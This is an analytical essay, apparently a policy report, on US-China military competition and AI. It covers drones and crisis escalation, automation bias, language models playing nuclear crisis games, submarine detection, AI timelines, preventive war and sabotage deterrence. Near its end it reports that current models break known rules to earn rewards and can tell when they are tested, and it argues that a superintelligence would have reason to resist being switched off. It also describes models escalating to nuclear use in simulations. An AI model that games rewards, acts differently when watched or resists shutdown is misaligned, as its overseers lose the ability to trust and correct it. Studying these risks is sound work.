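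A better test would be a channel that closed for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. This happened between the United States and Russia in 2020, when the pandemic stopped inspections under the New START treaty. At the end of 2022, after more than two and a half years without inspections, American officials still judged that Russia was probably within the treaty's warhead limit. Losing the inspections did not quickly set off a build-up, but the two countries were still exchanging data, and long-range missiles take years to build.

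Another approach is to look for actions a government was ready to take but didn't. Reuters found a case in 2026, during the trade truce Trump and Xi had agreed the previous autumn. The Commerce Department had flagged DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies as security risks, but held off blacklisting them because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. China kept its broadest rare-earth controls suspended for the year and then extended the pause to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the truce changed what the two governments did. But the truce did not prevent the November rule, and American critics would say that the restraint left real dangers in place.

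The truce has no inspectors or permanent staff. It has worked mostly because each country can hurt the other. American factories need Chinese minerals and magnets, and Chinese AI companies want American chips. Milley's call to Li was a kind of restraint that did depend on institutions, because it required a working telephone and some trust between two officers.

Restraint based on mutual dependence may not last until the 2040s. The United States is paying for magnet factories and China is building its own chip industry, each so that the other can no longer cut off its supplies. If both succeed, a confrontation would do less harm to each of them. In Richardson's equations this would lower *a*, and if *a* fell from 1 to 0.9 while *k* stayed at 0.8, the final level of arms would double from 50 to 100. But they would also have less to fear from each other's export controls, which could lower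 *k*. If *k* fell to 0.7 as well, the final level would be 50 again. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

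## Could AI and robotic forces turn a crisis into a war?

The United States and China could go on arming for decades without fighting each other. The danger would be greatest after a collision, a shootdown or a move against Taiwan, when each government would have to guess within hours what the other was about to do. AI and robots could make such a crisis harder to control in several ways, but most of these could also make it easier to control. For example, a navy may send a drone where it would not risk a crew, but a government is also less likely to go to war over a lost drone than over a lost crew. The two countries have had few such crises, so much of the evidence comes from wargames and surveys.

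### Is it safer to lose a drone than a crew?

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

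In December 2016, Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone about 90 kilometers off the Philippines. The crew of the *Bowditch*, the American ship that operated it, radioed them to give it back. The drone measured things like water temperature and cost about $150,000. Before China returned it, President-elect Donald Trump wrote that China could keep it.

The seizure was a much smaller crisis than the collision. But the lack of a crew probably also encouraged the seizure, since Chinese sailors would hardly have grabbed a crewed submersible in front of its mother ship. The collision was an accident and the seizure was deliberate, so comparing them can't show how much the presence of a crew mattered.

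*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) gives a closer comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg then ran an experiment with 28 people who had military experience, assigned at random to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died. All three teams that read about the crewed plane recommended a military strike on Katunia, and none of the drone teams did. If the crew had made no difference, chance would produce this split once in 35 times.

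The drone teams were noticeably relaxed, but they still wanted to respond with protests, fighter escorts or a show of force because they worried that Katunia would otherwise shoot at a crewed plane next. In a follow-up survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

These games probably overstate how readily real leaders retaliate for a lost crew. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, Richard Nixon sent a large naval force but did not strike. George W. Bush did not use force after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The finding about drones fits the record better. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump chose a cyberattack over an airstrike and stressed that nobody had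 been aboard. The players were all American, so the results may not apply to Chinese officers.

The same restraint could make incidents more common. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that leaders are more willing to start a confrontation when they can send drones, and another of his wargames suggested that rivals are more willing to shoot them down. If a drone incident were one fifth as likely as a crewed one to lead to fighting, replacing crews with drones would make war less likely only if there were fewer than about five times as many incidents. For the United States and China, nobody knows how the risk of escalation per incident or the number of incidents would change.

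Drone losses in the 2040s may provoke a stronger response than the loss of one cheap drone does now. If drones do most of a fleet's scouting and much of its shooting, destroying 500 of them would leave the crewed ships exposed, and commanders might treat the attack as the start of a war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response once they weaken a force.

### What does a machine's action mean?

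When a captain aims a gun at another ship but holds fire, any sailor can understand the threat. If an uncrewed boat does the same, the cause may be an order from its commanders, a badly written rule in its software, or a hacker who has taken control. The other crew may have to respond before finding out which.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame with autonomous forces. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, much as governments put troops on alert, but in a real crisis the other side might not be able to see a software setting. The systems' speed also led to unintended escalation, though a wargame can show only that this is possible, not how likely it is. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially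 attempts to de-escalate.

Machines can also operate more safely than people. Before the 2001 collision, American crews had filmed the Chinese pilot involved flying dangerously close to their planes. A drone programmed to keep a minimum distance would not fly that close. Uncertainty about who gave an order can also help, because a government that wants to avoid war can accept a rival's claim that its drone malfunctioned, even if it doubts the claim.

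Either country can program its drones cautiously without the other's agreement. In a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused or broke its word (Breaking Defense, 2024).

### How much time would leaders have?

Some analysts fear that autonomous weapons could start what CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls "flash wars". They usually compare these to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices briefly fell by about 9 percent. If two groups of armed drones each responded to the other within a second, they could make 120 moves in the two minutes an officer might need to work out what was happening.

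During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one market helped to stop the fall in share prices. No authority can pause a battle between the United States and China, but each country could limit how many times its drones may return fire before a person has to approve more. Commanders might resist such a limit if they thought the enemy had none.

A skirmish between drones would not necessarily become a war, because the drones would soon run out of ammunition and somebody would have to decide whether to send more. Faster software could give that person more time to think. If it sorted reports in five minutes instead of an hour, a president would have 55 more minutes to decide. Whether he used them would depend on what he stood to lose by waiting. A president who expected missiles to destroy his air bases within the hour would be under pressure to act at once, even with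 faster software.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Requiring an officer to approve an AI system's recommendations is a safeguard only if the officer sometimes rejects them. People can trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, or distrust it without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. Both errors have killed people. The Patriot missile crews that shot down friendly jets in 2003 trusted their system too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite error. The cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

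Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they thought was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries.

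The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if they had read that the adviser was well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a program. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education helps officers judge when to trust AI. The cadets may also have changed fewer answers partly because they were better at the task and had less reason to take advice. In practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

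Better software may make the problem harder to notice, because people tend to over-trust a system that is almost always right. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch half the errors, while a better program is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its users catch only a tenth of the errors. The better program still leaves far fewer uncaught errors (0.9 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent). But its errors would probably be concentrated in situations unlike its training data, and nobody has data from a war between the United States and China.

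### False data

An enemy may be able to mislead a decision-support system without breaking into it. Experts convened by RAND warned that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that had received wrong information (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). According to Yuan, some Chinese analysts also warn that cyberattacks on AI systems could lead a country to use nuclear weapons preemptively. They think neither side could reliably predict what the other's AI would recommend.

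False data has reached a nuclear warning system before. On November 9, 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American screens as a large Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

That check worked because the stations did not rely on the failed computer. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a tense day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, there is about a 9 percent chance that an attack is under way. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. But if both systems use the same falsified data, the chance stays at about 9 percent.

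AI can make deception harder by comparing many sensors and flagging one that disagrees with the rest. But both militaries also want AI to merge all the sensor data into a single picture, which can make deception easier to miss. An officer who sees only the merged picture could not check the individual sensors, as officers did during the 1979 NORAD false alarm.

### Language models playing crisis games

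The Pentagon already gives its staff access to language models, so some staff may ask them for advice in a crisis. Experiments in 2024 found that models often escalated simulated conflicts, but those models are now obsolete. Researchers ran experiments with later models in 2026, but those are no longer the latest either.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then chose an action from a list that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action they chose could differ from the one they announced. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

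Payne's game also included accidents, which replaced a model's action with a more violent one without its opponent knowing that this was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

Two other experiments tested models on single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, about half of which concerned escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models one move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate.

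| Experiment | What the models faced | How often they used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Games averaging about 16 turns | In 64 to 86 percent of games, depending on the model |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision per scenario | In under 2 percent of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | One decision, with no risk of retaliation | In 0 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model, the language and who was winning |

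These results differ partly because a long game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, so other factors must also contribute to the difference.

Models may escalate because of the goals they are given. In Touchent's instructions, the leadership expected to win. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models set their own aims and write their own moves, and the models avoided war. When one side was instead told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson, who work at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran only a few games and say they can't tell which feature of their design mattered.

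The wording and language of a prompt can also affect how much a model escalates. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasized coercion, while framing the situation in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the runs in English and in none of those in Japanese.

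These experiments are better evidence about the advice that could reach a president than about what the president would do. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious than the models. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. They recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Most of these recommendations were for threats, which in Payne's games provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down.

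Asking a model the same question many times would show that its answers vary, but would not remove a bias they all share. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes every weighing wrong in the same direction. If a general's staff all used the same model, ten officers could independently suggest the same bad idea.

### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

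The most dangerous use of AI in a crisis may be to find the weapons that give a country its second-strike capability. China hides some of its nuclear missiles on submarines and moves others on trucks. A submarine leaves faint traces, including sound, a wake and a small disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. AI can pick patterns out of noisy recordings and combine weak clues from many cheap sensors. It can also search satellite images for trucks much faster than people can.

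The US Navy has a defensive reason to hunt Chinese submarines, because many of them carry torpedoes and anti-ship missiles that could sink its aircraft carriers. But sensors that find those submarines can also find the ones with nuclear missiles. Jervis knew of no case in which a state had threatened its rival's deterrent in this way just by protecting itself, but AI could create one. China wants the same ability. According to a study quoted by Yuan, Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world.

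If a country has four missile submarines at sea and its enemy has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all four is the chance for each submarine raised to the fourth power.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

At 90 percent, neither side would feel safe. There would be a two in three chance that the United States had found every Chinese submarine, and a one in three chance that at least one was still hidden, with up to a dozen nuclear missiles aboard. That risk should be enough to stop an American president from attacking, but it might not reassure Beijing.

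Submarines of the same class make similar noises and often sail from the same base, so a method that finds one will probably find the others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has secretly developed a sensor that finds each submarine 99 percent of the time, and that without it the enemy finds each one 20 percent of the time. On average, the enemy has a 28 percent chance of finding any given submarine. If the finds were independent, the chance of finding all four would be 0.6 percent. Because the same sensor could find them all, the chance is about 10 percent.

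Building more of the same submarine would hardly help. With eight at sea instead of four, the chance of losing them all falls only from 10 percent to 9. The country would do better to spread its missiles among submarines, trucks and silos, since a single breakthrough is unlikely to defeat all three.

American submarines could be vulnerable too. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have made a century of progress, putting it about 50 years ahead of where engineers would otherwise expect it to be when the last Columbia-class submarine retires. This thought experiment leaves out the possibility that AI might also speed up work on hiding submarines, and the years still needed to build sensors and test them at sea.

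There are good reasons to doubt that the oceans will become transparent. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometers. If software searched it one square kilometer at a time and made a false detection in only 1 of every 10,000 squares, it would report 350 submarines that were not there. Ships or drones would have to check each report while the real submarines kept moving. AI also can't recover a sound that has faded completely into the background noise.

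An attacker must also sink the submarines it finds. If it finds each submarine 90 percent of the time and sinks 90 percent of those it finds, it has a 66 percent chance of finding all four but only a 43 percent chance of destroying them all. It would also have to destroy the missiles on land at about the same time. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks and could not confirm that they had destroyed even one. Satellites and drones have improved enormously since then, but so have the decoys used to protect launchers.

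A country that fears its submarines will be tracked can make them quieter, keep them in coastal waters its navy controls, and remove enemy sensors. China's 2016 seizure of a US underwater drone showed how easily a ship's crew can pick one up.

### More warheads or faster launches

A government that fears for its second-strike capability can build more nuclear weapons or prepare to fire them sooner. China is doing both. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to a little over 600 in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) lists about 3,700 warheads for the United States and 4,300 for Russia.

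The Pentagon's description of China's nuclear expansion as "massive" is compatible with its statement that production has slowed, though Schneider (2026) asks how both can be true in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. China would need to add about 67 warheads a year to reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030, compared with about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024 by the Pentagon's count. Materials could still slow China down, because the Pentagon thought that it would probably have to start making new plutonium this decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*.

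China has been developing what the Pentagon calls an early-warning counterstrike, in which it would launch its missiles before the enemy's arrived. It has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile launch within 90 seconds, and that commanders would get the warning after three or four minutes. A missile from the American mainland takes about 30 minutes to reach China, so Chinese leaders would have at most about 25 minutes to decide whether to launch. They might have only ten minutes if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

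A policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack makes a surprise attack less tempting, because the silos would be empty when the enemy's missiles arrived. But it also makes false alarms more dangerous. For decades China stored nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so a false alarm like the American one in 1979 could not have led to a launch within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists thought most warheads were still in storage but saw signs that this might be changing.

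AI-aided tracking is probably not the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. China was already building its new silo fields by 2021, and its strategists had worried about American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons for years before that. China's embassy in Washington says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, according to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*. Better American tracking would raise that minimum, so it could still keep the build-up going into the 2040s.

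A conventional war could also cause nuclear alarm without either side intending it. China has deployed a version of its DF-27 missile that carries a conventional warhead up to 8,000 kilometers, according to Erickson (2025). American satellites would detect the launch but could not identify the type of warhead. Yuan also warns that conventional and nuclear forces may share command and communication systems. If American software identified a Chinese command center as a target because it was directing attacks on ships, Beijing might take the strike as the first step in disarming its nuclear forces. China could reduce this risk by giving those forces their own command links, but an enemy could then tell which links to attack.

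## What if AI surpasses human experts before the 2040s?

Most forecasts of US and Chinese forces in the 2040s assume that people will still design them. In November 2026, two groups of forecasters concluded that AI may overtake human experts by about 2028. If they are roughly right, the military balance of the 2040s could depend on events before 2030. In that case, a government that feared falling behind would also have a new reason to attack early.

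### How soon do forecasters expect it?

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the project's latest forecasts. They all think that unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

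The main new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI doing research.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on both chips and methods, so if the supply of chips is not growing any faster, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and chips for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would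 have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup.

Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The forecasts also change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 that November (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). In August 2026 the group's dates had hardly changed since its previous update (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even under its most aggressive model at the time, the acceleration the group now believes in had less than a 4 percent chance.

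Other forecasters have expected slower change. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More recently, experts polled for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave AI an even chance of reliably completing eight-hour software tasks by 2030. That forecast already looks too slow, at least for work that is easy to check, since Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing much larger tasks. Its author nevertheless put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent.

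Slower forecasts of AI progress have recently been less accurate than faster ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But the faster forecasts have also been inaccurate. Measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, later revised to about 75 percent.

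The best argument for expecting a delay is that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that researchers with more ideas still have to wait for chips to test them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but that finding covers one software company over a short period. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it with physical lab experiments.

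The exact year when AI surpasses human experts matters less for planning for the 2040s than for planning for 2027. If a forecast of 2028 were a decade too early, AI would still do so before 2040.

### What early arrival would do to other forecasts

If AI cut the development time of a major weapon from two decades to five years, a weapon conceived in 2040 could be in use in 2045. The projections of chips, robots and satellites would also fail, because they extend growth rates from a period when people did nearly all the research.

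Geography and the number of potential recruits would be as predictable as before, but recruits would matter less if machines did most of the work. Official scenarios for 2040 remain useful if AI improves gradually. A planner who sees an even chance of superintelligence by 2035 should treat these scenarios as covering about half of the possibilities.

### Would the first superintelligence win?

Some writers think that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others. Their argument has four steps:

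1. AI takes over AI research, so that a small lead becomes a large one.
2. The leader's AI invents weapons that can defeat a nuclear power, for example by finding all its missile submarines or shooting down every missile.
3. The leader builds and deploys these weapons before its rival catches up.
4. The rival can no longer retaliate, so it has to accept the leader's terms.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. If research became ten times faster for the leader, the leader could make almost six years of progress at the old pace in that time, which illustrates the first step. But the argument needs all four steps, and if each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent.

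Physical production is the main obstacle to the third step. Suppose a missile shield takes six years to design and four to build. If AI designs it ten times faster but construction still takes four years, the project falls from ten years to 4.6. A rival seven months behind would still have four years to build its own shield or find a way around the first. China might even finish first, because it makes more robots, drones and parts. AI could also speed up factories, and a cyberattack needs no factory, so the obstacle is much weaker for some weapons than for others.

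The United States may also lose some of its lead to espionage. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. But the United States has several times as many chips to run such models on, so espionage would narrow the gap in the quality of AI researchers faster than the gap in how many each country could run. Armed forces also have to absorb what their scientists invent. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military that can't do this is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

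James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the fourth step in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Fearon argues that even AGI could not make it safe to launch a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from networks and deliver warheads in other ways. The attacker could never test the whole plan in advance, and a handful of surviving warheads would ruin it. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

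Fearon's argument identifies specific obstacles an attacker would have to overcome. This makes it more convincing than the reply that people can no more judge what a superintelligence could do than gorillas can judge what people can do. That reply is a reason for humility, but it would support any claim about superintelligence equally well. Fearon's argument applies best to a defender that has spent years preparing, so a country that neglected its second-strike capability could not rely on it.

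### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Even if decisive advantage is unlikely, fear that a rival will gain it could start a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained how two states can fight even when both would be better off with a peaceful bargain. The rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and nothing can hold it to that promise. This commitment problem can lead to a preventive war, which a state fights to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

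Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 in each of two periods. A is stronger now and would win a war with probability 0.8, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 20. A war now would settle the dispute for both periods, so its expected value to A is 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

Suppose B concedes everything in the first period, which gives A 100. Let *p* be A's chance of winning in the second period. A could then get 100*p* − 20 by fighting, so B has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 100*p* − 20, or 80 + 100*p*, to A. If A expects *p* to fall below 0.6, it does better by attacking now than by accepting even a full concession today.

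Both sides would do better with a lasting bargain than with war. A split of 75 for A and 25 for B in both periods would give A 150 and B 50, while war would give A 140 and B at most 40. But if *p* is going to fall to 0.3, A knows today that B will have no reason to keep handing over 75 in the second period, when A could get only 10 by fighting. Peace therefore gives A no more than 110, less than it would get from war.

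Either country could see itself as A. American planners worry about China's factories and its growing nuclear arsenal, while Chinese planners might fear an American company that is close to building superintelligence.

A will rarely know how close B is to superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that B is about to acquire it. If B does, A would have no chance of winning a war and would give in without a fight. Otherwise, A's chance of winning stays at 0.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 60(1 − *q*) to A, and A does better by attacking if *q* is above one third. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of war.

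| Cost of war to A | How likely B's breakthrough must be before A attacks |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 33% |
| 40 | More than 50% |
| 50 | More than 67% |
| 60 or more | A never attacks |

Uncertainty makes A slightly more patient than it would be if it knew its average odds for certain, because waiting lets it avoid a hopeless war. But A's estimate can change overnight, and that can start a war. At a cost of 20, A stays at peace if it puts *q* at 20 percent, but attacks if a false intelligence report raises that to 50 percent. B could deny the report, but A couldn't rely on the denial, because B would also deny a true one.

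In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagree about how to respond to this. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed is the danger because competitors cut corners. Kreps's proposal also requires governments to be open, which they are unlikely to be if they fear attack.

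Abrupt progress in AI is more dangerous than gradual progress. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits come slowly, the weaker state has time to respond and would lose more by attacking than by waiting. Attacking looks better to the weaker state if a small lead could suddenly become decisive.

Nuclear weapons, however, discourage an attack, because the losses from a nuclear war would far exceed 60 out of total stakes of 200. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb. President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Attacking a country that already has hundreds of warheads would be much riskier.

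*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that either country would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over computers that appear to be doing no harm. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and visible evidence of runaway AI progress could change leaders' minds. The forecasts of November 2026 have already made the subject harder to dismiss.

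### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

An attack on an AI project could take far fewer resources than a war. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of AI at Meta) base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state tried to dominate through AI, a rival would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers. If every power knows this, none should make the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

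Their critics, including the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. A saboteur also can't be sure that it has found every copy of a model. The record of similar attacks is mixed at best. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed Iran's nuclear program. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret nuclear program.

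Supporters can answer that sabotage doesn't have to work every time. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, restraint 50, and a failed bid for dominance −25. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, a bid is worth 100 − 125*s* on average, so any *s* above 40 percent should deter the state from trying. Sabotage that only delays a bid may also be enough if it gives the rival time to catch up. But both sides would have to roughly agree on *s*, and a government confident in its own security might not.

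A deeper problem with the theory is that protecting a project weakens the deterrent. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, lists three ways to avert an attack on AGI development. A state can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival with openness or shared technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires data centers to stay vulnerable, but any company would want to protect them against criminals and spies. A rival could see the stronger security as the start of a bid for dominance, which is a classic security dilemma. Threats of retaliation have a different weakness, since a victim may not know whether its computers were sabotaged, or by whom.

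Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a race than to prevent one. If a cyberattack failed and the attacker moved on to missiles, sabotage could also start the war it was meant to avoid.

### How a race could lead to loss of control

Deterrence and preventive war both rest on the assumption that the winner of an AI race would control its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that joins such a race faces three dangers. It could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI itself. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but if either country lost control of its AI, both would lose.

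The problem starts in training, where developers reward a system for behavior that looks right. Many different goals can produce that behavior, so the system may act differently once it has more freedom. Current models already break rules they know about to earn rewards, and can often tell when someone is testing them. A superintelligence might harm people without hating them, by using resources they needed. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

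Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes it more likely, because a powerful system is quicker and easier to build if its makers don't have to show that it is safe. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws people and chips away from it. Governments become more secretive, so researchers in the two countries cannot learn from each other's mistakes. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one released it would be about 40 percent.

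In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a safety case for racing, arguing that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China doesn't attack first and Washington uses its lead to improve safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. The plan also requires a reliable measure of the lead. If the US government thought China was seven months behind but could not rule out a gap of only two months, it would find it hard to pause for six months.

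They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and think American companies and officials largely created that story. China's public statements support them, but public statements are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret.

### Does a shared danger give both sides a reason to stop?

Neither government gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. Whether that leads to restraint depends on how likely and how bad they think a loss of control would be. In the prisoner's dilemma set out at the beginning, a state gets 4 by arming alone and 3 if both hold back. Suppose that racing for superintelligence has the same payoffs, except that it also brings a risk *r* of a loss of control worth −16 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 20*r*, which is less than 3 if *r* is above 5 percent. A government that believed the risk was that high would rather both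 sides held back than race alone, as in the stag hunt.

An official who considered losing control no worse than losing to the rival, and valued both outcomes at 1, would race unless *r* was above one third. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear this attitude, which they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Even a frightened government might join a race its rival had already started if it thought its own project added little to a danger it could not escape.

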